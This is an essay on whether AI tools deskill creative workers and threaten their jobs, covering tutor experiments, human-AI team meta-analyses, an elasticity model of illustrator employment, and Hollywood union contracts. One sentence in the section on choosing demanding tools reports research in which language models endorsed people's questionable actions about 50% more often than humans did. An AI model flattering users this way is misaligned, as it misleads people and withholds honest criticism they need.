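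| Hybrid intelligence | Works as above, with a high degree of control, and keeps learning | The illustrator and the tool also improve by learning from each other |

Sherson and colleagues see a substantial risk of deskilling when managers hand tasks to a machine without thinking about the organisation around it, even with a "human in the loop", a phrase companies often use to reassure people. Hybrid intelligence is a special case of the human-in-the-loop arrangement. The system must make its workings clear to users, users must help develop it, and the company must collect feedback deliberately, for example by running experiments. The company often has to change how several departments work too. A software seller therefore can't provide hybrid intelligence on its own. For example, a tool might mark every shadow it has altered so that an illustrator can learn from the changes, but she won't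 study them if the publisher allows her only two hours per cover.

Rafner and Sherson applied the approach to creative work in a 2023 position paper with Beaty, Kaufman and Lubart. According to Aarhus University's *Creativity in the age of generative AI*, they want researchers to spend less time asking whether AI can be creative and more time studying what happens when people create with it. Most earlier studies focused on the AI's abilities and the design of the interaction. The paper calls for psychologists to compare people's thinking, motivation and confidence when they create with and without AI, and for research on how people learn. It also argues that keeping people closely involved is more ethical and usually more efficient in the long term.

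Applied to deskilling, these proposals ask a designer to do roughly the following:

1. Decide which skills users should keep or gain.
2. Leave users the tasks that exercise those skills.
3. Let users see, adjust and reverse what the system does in the other tasks.
4. Develop the tool with its users, and change the work around it where necessary.
5. Measure what users can do without the tool, and redesign it if they are getting worse.

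For *Addressing Deskilling as a Result of Human-AI Augmentation in the Workplace* (2024), Huseynova interviewed eight experts on AI and work. One described sorting tasks by time and effort. A company would use AI to help with quick but demanding tasks and hand slow, easy ones over to it entirely. By this method, AI would take over colouring backgrounds, which is slow and fairly easy, even though assistants learn from doing it. Another expert thought that better tools would cause more deskilling, because an employee who always gets a good summary stops practising reading long documents.

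None of these works tested the central claim. Shneiderman offers a framework with examples, Rafner and colleagues an essay, and Sherson and colleagues a way of describing systems. The position paper is a research agenda. But other researchers have tested two promised benefits of hybrid intelligence, better results and continued learning.

### Better results do not show better skills

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They reported differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' averages. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23), so the combinations did not meet Dellermann's standard of beating both.

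Creative work looked more promising than decision-making. When the task was to choose between set options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, they did slightly better (g = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance (95% interval −0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but only 34 of the 370 results concerned creation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a good picture takes inspiration but also a lot of routine filling-in, which AI may do at least as well as a person. Illustrators' assistants get practice from that filling-in, though, and could lose that practice if AI did the work.

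These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because most of them used AI that didn't generate anything. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse newer experiments on generative AI, and the October update covered 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

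The 2024 analysis contains one practical argument for preserving skill. In an experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, AI alone 73%, and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, an illustrator whose judgment has weakened will get less out of her tool. But the comparison is between different tasks, and it didn't include people who had lost a skill.

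A good joint result can also hide such a loss. Suppose an illustrator's covers score 70 out of 100 when she works alone, a tool's covers score 65, and their joint covers score 80. Two years later she scores 60 alone, a newer tool scores 75, and together they score 85. The joint score has risen by 5 points and is still higher than either score alone, but her solo score has fallen by 10. Vaccaro and colleagues warn in *AutoAnalysis* that their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

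Riva and colleagues therefore recommend assessing separately what a person can do, what an organisation can do, and what people and AI achieve together. They give an encouraging example from the large customer service study in which AI suggestions helped novices most. When the AI system went down, agents kept part of their productivity gain, which suggests that they had learned from using it. The developers had trained the system on messages from the best agents, so newer agents could see how skilled colleagues handled a problem. So a tool can teach people even if a company buys it only to speed up their work.

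### Tutors that hold back the answer

Some of the strongest evidence for protective design comes from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. One group used a version of GPT-4 that solved problems on request, another used a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld solutions, and a third had no AI. Riva and colleagues report that the unrestricted version raised practice marks by 48% but lowered marks in a later exam without AI by 17%. If students without AI averaged 50 in both, students with the unrestricted version would have averaged 74 in practice and about 42 in the exam.

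The tutor version largely avoided the fall. The researchers assigned the versions, so the difference between them can't come from better students choosing the better tool. But the tutor both gave students teachers' hints and withheld the answers, and it is unclear which of these helped. The tutor's users ended up about where they would have been without AI, and *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions against reading the result as a gain.

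An AI tutor can sometimes teach more than a class. In a study of 194 physics undergraduates by Kestin and colleagues, students learned more in less time from a tutor built on established teaching methods than from a class that used the same kind of active learning, according to Riva and colleagues. The study compared the tutor with a lesson, whereas Bastani's students without AI practised alone. It measured only what students had learned immediately afterwards.

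People can also use an ordinary chatbot as a tutor. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, the economists Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or other AI tools. Everyone took a test immediately afterwards, then took another test and wrote a second essay a week later, all without AI. Of the students who used AI, 61% worked with it (mainly by having it explain concepts), 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both.

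The table compares each group's results with those of the students who had no AI, in standard deviations. Students who had AI had it only for the first essay.

| Use of AI | First essay | Essay a week later | First test | Test a week later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As a tutor | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.34 | +0.24 |
| Both | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.58 | +0.28 |
| To write for them | +1.50 | −0.14 | +0.29 | −0.24 |

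Students who had AI write for them handed in much better essays than anyone else, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. Those who used it as a tutor kept more of their gains. This fits the idea that people learn from AI when it explains things and not when it does the work for them, but the evidence is weak. Students chose how to use the tool, and only six or seven of them (9%) had it do the work. Most of the differences after a week could be due to chance. Most students also used the full 35 minutes, although they could have stopped earlier, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who use AI to save time.

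Contractor and Reyes also looked for experiments in which researchers randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same tool, and found six. Steering raised later test scores in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four was Bastani's. In the other three, learners got written guidance, followed a structured series of prompts or had to take notes. In the fifth experiment, a tutor that led students through the work taught them no more than plain ChatGPT. In the sixth, written guidance made students paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results. Because written guidance raised scores in only one of the two experiments that tried it, designers can't assume that a method will protect learning without testing it in their own tool.

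### Showing people what they hand over

A designer can also leave the AI unrestricted and try to influence what people ask it for. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 704 British adults, who practised ten fraction problems and then solved six without AI. The assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only if someone explicitly asked for it.

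Some participants received metacognitive feedback, meant to help them monitor their own thinking. After each problem, a short message described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice next time. For example, it might say that the assistant had done everything except the last subtraction. The feedback did not include advice to use AI less. Other participants could earn points for relying on themselves. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer. The points had no monetary value. Another group received both the feedback and the points.

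| Group | Problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Correct on the test without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and reward | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00). It also raised the odds of solving a test problem (odds ratio 1.51, 95% interval 0.98 to 2.33). On average across the groups with AI, people who had received feedback solved about 66% of the six test problems and those who hadn't solved 60%, a difference of a third of a problem. Maier and colleagues had announced in advance that they would test only for an improvement, and on that test the difference is significant (p = 0.030). A test that also allowed for harm would have narrowly missed the usual threshold.

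The AI-only group did not do significantly worse than the group without AI, so there was little damage for the feedback to prevent. People who received the feedback did about as well as those who had practised alone. As with Bastani's tutor, there is some evidence that the feedback protected skill but none that it improved it further. Maier and colleagues suspect that having to ask explicitly for an answer already discouraged people from asking. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked for one, whereas most people given AI in Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment said they had mainly used it to get answers.

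It is also unclear why the feedback worked. It seems to have interrupted a habit. People who had just asked for a complete answer asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. But the feedback did not make people's predictions of their own test scores more accurate, so they may not have understood their abilities any better. They may have disliked reading repeatedly that the assistant had done most of the work. The reward, by contrast, reduced overall use of the assistant but did not significantly reduce requests for complete answers.

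An illustrator's tool could give similar feedback, perhaps by showing her that she had painted the shadows herself on only two of her last ten covers. She could ignore it, and we can't tell from the test on fractions whether she would.

### Why hints may work in fractions and fail in ideas

Tutors designed to protect learning generally help by giving hints, but coach-like hints did not help in the creativity experiments by Kumar and colleagues and may have done harm. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Bastani's tutor did well compared with a version that gave the answers away, but not compared with practising alone. In Kumar's experiments, people who saw ready-made ideas or answers did not do detectably worse afterwards, so there was no loss for hints to prevent.

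The tasks also differ. Someone who learns from a hint to find a common denominator can use that method on the next fraction problem. A good hint about strange uses for a pair of trousers may be useless for a shoe, because there is no comparable method for thinking of strange uses. General advice on finding ideas should carry over better, but it can distract people who would have thought of something themselves.

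Timing may matter even more, since Liu's participants, unlike Kumar's, could ask for a hint when they got stuck. Those who mainly asked for hints solved about 5 percentage points more in the final test than in the pretest, while those who mainly asked for answers solved 11 points fewer. The two groups had similar pretest scores, which strengthens the comparison, but people who prefer hints may also be more determined. Researchers know little about what happens to someone who stays stuck. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) found no earlier study of whether a tutor that withholds answers adapts its help when a student still can't continue.

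A tool can also help people develop ideas without giving hints. Maier and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model asked people questions to draw out their own ideas instead of supplying any. The ideas were as good, and people still felt they were their own, but they found the work harder. This is promising for a novelist who wants to keep her own voice, but the experiment looked at ideas people had with the tool's help and doesn't show whether they later had better ones alone.

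Creative work probably contains both kinds of task. Perspective, anatomy and the direction of shadows have rules and recognisable mistakes, as fractions do, but deciding to show the lighthouse from a drowning sailor's point of view does not. If this explanation is right, a tool should give hints about shadows once the illustrator has painted some, and give no hints while she is looking for an idea. A drawing school could test this by randomly assigning students to receive hints before they start, hints after a first attempt, or no hints, and then having them plan and finish a picture unaided a few months later.

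### Whether people will choose the harder tool

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already offer study modes that ask guiding questions, but their ordinary chatbots remain available. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that people get around restrictions when they can use an unrestricted assistant. Withholding answers can also discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system, so those who most need practice may benefit least from a strict tutor. Riva and colleagues report a similar problem in decision-making. Tools that forced people to think before accepting an AI's recommendation made them rely on it less, but people also liked those tools less.

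People's preferences also depend on what they want from the work. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, most people who used AI asked it to explain things. They had been told to learn the topic, and each correct test answer earned them a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes. Liu's participants had no such incentive, and most of those with AI asked it for answers. The experiments differed in many other ways, but it makes sense that people avoid shortcuts when they have a reason to learn. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* mentions a survey of science and engineering students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

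Users may not notice how a tool affects their learning, which makes it hard to choose one on that basis. In Bastani's study, students with unrestricted AI did not notice that it had lowered their exam scores. In the essay experiment, students who had worked without AI thought that using it would have raised their second test score by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual effect was 3.9. Those who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3.0, so experience may correct the error. Feedback and occasional unassisted tests could help other users judge how a tool affects their learning.

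Even when the illustrator draws the lighthouse cover herself and uses a tool only for criticism, the arrangement depends on her wanting criticism. Riva and colleagues cite research in which language models endorsed people's actions, including questionable ones, about 50% more often than other people did. Participants preferred the more flattering models and trusted them more. An illustrator who picks a tool that praises all her covers would still get practice, but she would learn less from it.

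Professionals have another reason to avoid demanding tools, because their clients pay for finished work. Suppose a cover takes our illustrator 20 hours by hand and 12 with a tool that does the finishing. If her fee is the same either way, working by hand adds 8 hours per cover for no extra pay. The publisher might benefit from employing someone who can still repair a bad picture, but it has little reason to pay for her practice if she also works for its competitors.

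She could compromise by finishing every fifth cover herself. Five covers would then take 68 hours, compared with 60 if she always used the tool and 100 if she never did. Her publisher would have to give her a longer deadline for every fifth cover, but she would need no special software. It is unknown how much of her skill this would preserve, and a beginner would almost certainly need to draw more often.

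## Does augmentation protect creative jobs?

A tool can keep an illustrator's skills sharp and still leave her without work. Defenders of co-creative AI often argue that a tool that assists people will not replace them. The argument has three steps:

1. The tool works well only when a skilled person uses it.
2. That person therefore remains valuable to whoever pays for the work.
3. So her job is safe.

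Each step can fail even if the one before it holds. For example, a tool might need an illustrator but not ten of them.

### Does the tool still need a skilled person?

*GenTune* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied how five professionals and five students use image generators to design settings for games and films. The generators produced useful references but rarely what the client wanted. Changing one part of a picture often spoiled its lighting or style, and some designers found it quicker to repaint that part by hand.

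The designers were needed largely because the tools had faults, which developers are trying to correct. GenTune, for example, lets a designer click on the cars in a 1930s street scene, see which words of the prompt produced them, and ask for a tram instead. By late 2026, ordinary products from Adobe and OpenAI could also change one part of an image without altering the rest, so clients have less reason to hire someone to make such repairs.

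For the first step to hold, a person with the tool must also do better than the tool alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' averages suggest that when the AI is better than the person, adding the person may make the result worse. But the averages cover many kinds of task, and a publisher may care about qualities that experiments don't score, such as whether the illustrator understands the author's readers.

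Another defence of the first step is that jobs consist of many tasks, some of which machines can't do. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) cites his 2018 research with Mitchell and Rock, which found no occupation out of 950 in which machine learning could do every task. Machine learning models have improved a lot since then. Even if some tasks still need a person, a publisher can give those tasks to someone it already employs. An editor can discuss the brief with the author and choose between generated covers, perhaps less well than an illustrator would, but well enough for many books.

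### Needed but cheap

Clients can still need illustrators but pay each of them very little if enough illustrators compete for the work. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh, most of them students, in mid-2025. Generative AI was part of the work of 21 of them, 16 said it was replacing freelancers, and 13 were in both groups. But 11 of the 16 thought it was replacing other people, such as beginners or those who did simple tasks. One said AI would replace "those who cannot do anything."

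These freelancers were relying on a version of the augmentation argument, in which anyone who masters the tool is safe. Hasan calls their situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer adopts AI to keep up, but competitors and clients have it too, so the work looks easier and its price falls. One marketer said that when she asked clients why they were offering less, they replied that they could do the work with AI. Being able to do it was enough for them to lower the offer, even if they never did.

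Only three of the 30 participants directly described pressure on prices, and none said their own use of AI had lowered their earnings. Hasan therefore presents the bind as a hypothesis to test, for example by tracking what clients offer for the same type of task over time.

Clients can also benefit from augmentation by asking designers for more work. One of the GenTune designers said clients now expected good revisions every day instead of every few days.

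### Ten illustrators and a faster tool

Suppose ten illustrators each draw 24 covers a year at £1,000 a cover, and a tool lets each of them draw 48. Competition halves the price to £500, so an illustrator who draws 48 covers still earns £24,000. All ten can earn that much only if publishers buy 480 covers a year at the lower price, up from 240.

The elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is 0, publishers buy the same number of covers at any price. If it is 1, they spend the same total whatever the price, so they buy twice as many covers at half the price.

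More generally, suppose a tool multiplies each worker's output by g, prices fall in proportion, and the elasticity is always e. Sales then grow by a factor of g^e. Since each worker produces g times as much,

new employment = old employment × g^e ÷ g = old employment × g^(e − 1).

For the ten illustrators, g is 2.

| Elasticity (e) | Covers sold per year | Illustrators employed |
| --- | --- | --- |
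| 0 | 240 | 5 |
| 0.5 | about 339 | about 7 |
| 1 | 480 | 10 |
| 1.5 | about 679 | about 14 |

In this model, employment falls whenever the elasticity is below 1, and it falls further with a more powerful tool. With an elasticity of 0.5, a tool that quadrupled output would leave five of the ten jobs.

Employment can also grow. Brynjolfsson gives the example of jet engines, which let a pilot carry passengers much further in an hour. Demand for flights rose so much that airlines employed more pilots, though he warns that modern technologies may not follow this pattern.

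Demand for covers is probably less elastic. A novel needs only one, and few publishers would bring out twice as many novels because each cover cost £500 less. Small businesses that could not afford an illustrator might buy many more pictures at half the price, but they can also generate pictures themselves.

The model leaves out several things that could change the result, including the cost of the tool. If the tool adds £50 to the cost of each cover, the price can fall only to £550 unless illustrators are paid less, and publishers will order fewer extra covers. The model also leaves out changes in pay. If five illustrators lose their work, some will probably offer to draw for less, which could save a few jobs but leave everyone worse paid.

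Changes in quality could help or hurt illustrators. Better covers might attract more orders at any given price. But if publishers demand twice as many revisions because the tool is faster, a cover may take as long as it did before. All ten illustrators would then keep their jobs but gain no time or money.

The most serious omission is competition from covers made without an illustrator. With an elasticity of 1.5, the tool would raise employment from ten illustrators to about 14. If publishers then generated 29% of those covers themselves, employment would return to ten. If they generated half, it would fall to about seven, even though demand was highly elastic and the tool had made every illustrator more productive.

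### Using AI to do a colleague's job

An illustrator can also use AI for work that she would otherwise have paid someone else to do. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), a book about AI in the creative industries, describes an illustrator who campaigns against image generators but has a language model write her marketing copy, draft her contracts and code her website. This is augmentation for her, but a copywriter, a paralegal and a web developer may each have lost work as a result.

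Musicians seem to draw a similar line. The book reports a 2026 survey of more than 1,100 producers, songwriters and sound engineers, in which 38% used AI to help with mixing but only 21% used it to compose or write lyrics. Many sound engineers mix for a living, though some respondents were engineers using AI for their own work.

Woodbridge and O'Hare go too far when they say that AI displaces people however it is used, because an illustrator who could never have afforded a copywriter takes no one's work by using AI to write copy. Their argument is stronger for companies that would otherwise have hired a whole team. They report that fewer than ten people at Imaginae, an AI film studio, are producing what would have taken 60 to 80 people five years ago, by the team's own estimate. But the studio might not have been able to afford the project with 60 people.

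Some research tools are modelled on the departments of a studio. *AnimAgents* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for planning animated films in which one AI agent acts as project manager and passes work to four others, responsible for ideas, scripts, design and art. Sixteen professionals rated the system better than a single agent at coordinating the work and keeping it consistent. In a week-long trial with four creators, it made commercial studio work more efficient but was limited for original work.

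An independent animator who uses AnimAgents may not displace anyone, because independents usually do all these stages themselves. But in a studio, a creative director normally works with writers, designers and storyboard artists, and the system could augment the director's work by doing some of these colleagues' work. The researchers did not study its effect on employment, but one of Hasan's participants described something similar at software companies, where he said junior positions had disappeared and one senior graphic designer could now do the work of four people.

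The claim that AI needs a skilled person may therefore be true for the director but not for most of the team. Keeping a human in control of the tool does little to protect a storyboard artist's job if that human is her boss.

### When a promise to assist is deceptive

Tom Sorell bases his complaint about deceptive promises on collaborative robots, which work close to people in factories. Managers often introduce these robots with the message that they will assist workers and not replace them. But if a robot acquires a worker's skills while assisting him, the company may later dismiss him. Sorell argues that the worker has then been harmed twice, by losing his job and by being deceived.

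One of Sorell's examples is Baxter, a two-armed robot that a worker could train by moving its arms through a task. Its developers compared it to an eager apprentice that would free people for more interesting work. Sorell finds this comparison misleading, because an apprentice spends years learning from a master, whereas Baxter could copy the movements directly and easily take the worker's place on the line.

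The objection applies to creative software if it learns from its users. When an illustrator repairs a generated cover, her changes can become training data, as translators' corrections can, and she may have helped improve a product that publishers use instead of her. But her own contribution is tiny, and the model might have improved just as much without it, so it is harder for her to say that she trained her replacement than it is for a factory worker who trains the robot on his own line.

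The industry has also sent conflicting messages. _What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?_ (2026) notes that companies market image and video generators as support for artists, while technology executives predict that AI will replace creative jobs outright. This doesn't prove deception, since the promise and the prediction may come from different companies. The case for deception would be stronger if a single company promised artists support while telling investors that AI would replace creative jobs.

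Managers who falsely promise that jobs are safe may not be lying, because they often don't know what a new machine will eventually be able to do. But they shouldn't guarantee something they don't know. Sorell thinks companies must brief workers who help to automate their own skills, so that the workers can decide with full information. A software company could similarly tell illustrators whether it trains on their corrections and admit that it can't promise their jobs will last. Illustrators would then no longer be deceived, but they could still lose their jobs.

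### Artists who do not want to be augmented

The augmentation argument also assumes that people want the help. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew report that most of the artists they surveyed did not want to be "augmented." One had stopped using image generators after learning that developers had trained them on artists' work without permission. Another no longer updated Photoshop and had to keep turning off its new features.

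About a third of the artists said their bosses or clients encouraged them to use AI, and about a third said their bosses or clients discouraged it. Those who said they were encouraged tended to have more formal jobs. One said a former boss had told employees they needed to embrace AI if they wanted a future in the company. Those who said they were discouraged were mostly freelancers or people who worked directly with clients. An illustrator said publishers firmly discouraged AI, while advertisers discouraged it less.

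A defender of augmentation could reply that workers have rarely had a veto over their tools. A newspaper designer in the 1990s who refused to use a computer would probably have lost her job, and few people would say her employer had wronged her. This is a fair reply to someone who only dislikes learning new software, but it is less convincing for an artist who thinks the tool exploits other artists, since her employer is asking her to take part in something she considers wrong.

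Refusing AI doesn't protect a job either, unless clients value the refusal. One illustrator said many of her clients worked with her partly because she didn't use generative AI. But when clients mainly want speed, artists who refuse AI have to compete with people who use it. A third of the artists said they now faced shorter deadlines, and hardly any reported longer ones.

Even if AI made every illustrator's job secure, some illustrators would still have reason to object, because they would no longer be doing the kind of work they had wanted to do.

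### Steering technology towards people

Some economists accept that AI won't protect jobs automatically but believe that governments and companies can steer it to do so. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe how automation moves tasks from people to machines and can reduce the demand for labour even as productivity rises. New tasks can give people work again, so the effect on jobs depends a lot on which technologies companies develop.

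Brynjolfsson argues that augmentation preserves workers' bargaining power. If people and AI together can do things that neither could do alone, employers still need the people, who can demand a share of the gains. If AI imitates what people already do, employers can manage without them. A government could still redistribute the wealth, but people whose work nobody needed would have little power to stop a later government from ending the payments. He calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing, who proposed imitating a human in conversation as a test of machine intelligence.

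Brynjolfsson uses "augmentation" to mean enabling people to do things they never could before. A tool that halves the time an illustrator needs for an ordinary cover doesn't meet that standard, although its maker may advertise it as augmentation. A picture book whose illustrations change with each reader's choices might meet it. The illustrator could design the characters and their world, and the AI could draw thousands of variations that she would never have time to draw herself. Such a book would be a new product rather than a cheaper version of an existing one.

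Brynjolfsson argues that new products matter more in the long run than automating existing work. If ancient Greek engineers had automated every job of their time, people would have had plenty of clay pots and free time, but no modern medicine. He still thinks the incentives favour imitation, because researchers find it easier to copy an existing ability than to invent a new one. Managers can also automate a task without redesigning the business, and can cut wages more easily than find new customers.

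Taxes add to this. Citing work by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo, Brynjolfsson says the United States taxes labour much more heavily than equipment. He compares two companies that each make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both may pay the same corporate tax, but only the first pays payroll taxes, and its employees also pay tax on their wages. He wants governments to correct this imbalance and to support training, which companies tend to neglect.

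These changes would affect staff illustrators more than freelancers. An American publisher doesn't pay payroll tax on a freelancer's fee, so cutting that tax wouldn't make freelancers cheaper to hire. They might benefit more from public money for training or for new kinds of illustrated work.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) doubts that augmentation and automation are distinct enough to guide policy. It criticises Brynjolfsson's praise of Amazon for reinventing the bookshop instead of replacing cashiers with robots. The paper asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and whether its warehouse machines augment the workers or the other way round. Amazon greatly expanded what customers could do, but that didn't necessarily strengthen the position of its warehouse workers.

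The paper also points out that the incentives to automate are old and deeply embedded in modern societies. Brynjolfsson agrees that companies won't change course just because someone asks them to, so he wants to change the incentives. But companies that profit from automation may oppose such reforms, and his own theory predicts that they will gain political power as workers lose it.

### What Hollywood's unions won

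Workers can also bargain over how employers use a tool, whatever its design. A tool built on the principles of hybrid intelligence teaches its users as they work, but it would still let a publisher hire five illustrators instead of ten. A contract can forbid such cuts or make them expensive.

American film and television writers won such a contract in 2023 after a strike that lasted 148 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require them to. It must tell them if material it gives them comes from AI, and it can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit. The agreement does not ban AI, despite the title of Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned*. Many of the visual artists in the survey have no such right to refuse to use AI.

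According to Rutgers University's account, the agreement also set minimum staff numbers for writers' rooms, the teams that write a series. This could do more to protect jobs than the rules on AI. Suppose a contract requires three writers for each of 100 series. If AI doubles what each writer can produce, the studios still have to employ 300 writers. But if they make only 80 series, they need only 240. Under such a contract, studios can't respond to higher productivity by cutting a series' staff below the minimum, but they can still commission fewer series.

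The writers' 2026 agreement runs until May 2030. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026), it keeps all the 2023 protections and adds a requirement that companies notify the union in writing when they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but it has no veto and no guaranteed fee. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI.

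The 2026 agreement also requires companies to employ two writers in addition to the showrunner during production on more streaming and pay-television series. Yet in its summary, the guild acknowledges that there are fewer jobs because the industry has contracted. Many of its members still can't find work, even though they have some of the best protection against AI in any creative occupation.

Actors won more protection from AI in 2026. Their 2023 agreement had centred on consent and payment, which help an actor whose face or voice a studio wants to copy but are less useful to one who loses a part to a "synthetic performer". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* defines this as a performer created entirely by generative AI and not modelled on a specific person. RedShark News (2026) reports that producers must now show "significant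 additional value" before using a synthetic performer in place of a live actor. Union leaders expect this test, together with an arbitration clause, to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. The test's effect will depend largely on whether arbitrators count a large cost saving as additional value.

These agreements bind only the companies that sign them. A new studio that makes films with AI and employs no union members can ignore them, as can someone who makes videos at home. If audiences move to these films and videos, union members can lose work without any studio breaking its contract.

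### Why freelancers have less protection

Freelance illustrators lack the kind of protection that screenwriters and actors have. Short contracts alone don't explain this, because screenwriters and actors also move from job to job. Hollywood's unions negotiate with large studios that bargain as a group, and a strike can stop most production. An illustrator may have a dozen clients in several countries, and if she refuses a job, the publisher can ask someone else or generate the cover with AI.

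Competition law can also be an obstacle. In the United States, employees may bargain collectively, but independent contractors can break the law by agreeing on minimum prices. Only 38% of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed worked in an industry with organised labour, and only 12% were union members. More than half thought AI had reduced their individual bargaining power.

Informal agreements are hard to enforce. One of Hasan's participants said that freelancers in his community had an unwritten rule never to design a logo for less than five dollars, but that people now charged one to three. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, and then template websites and AI. Nobody could punish those who broke the rule, and a beginner with no reviews had a good reason to break it.

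A freelancer can still ask for some of the terms the writers won. An illustrator's contract could require the publisher to disclose any AI images in its brief, let her decline to use AI, and forbid the publisher from licensing her cover for AI training. Many publishers would lose little by agreeing to these terms, so she might get them. A promise of future work would be much harder to get, and a minimum staffing rule would not help her if the publisher can decide to hire nobody.
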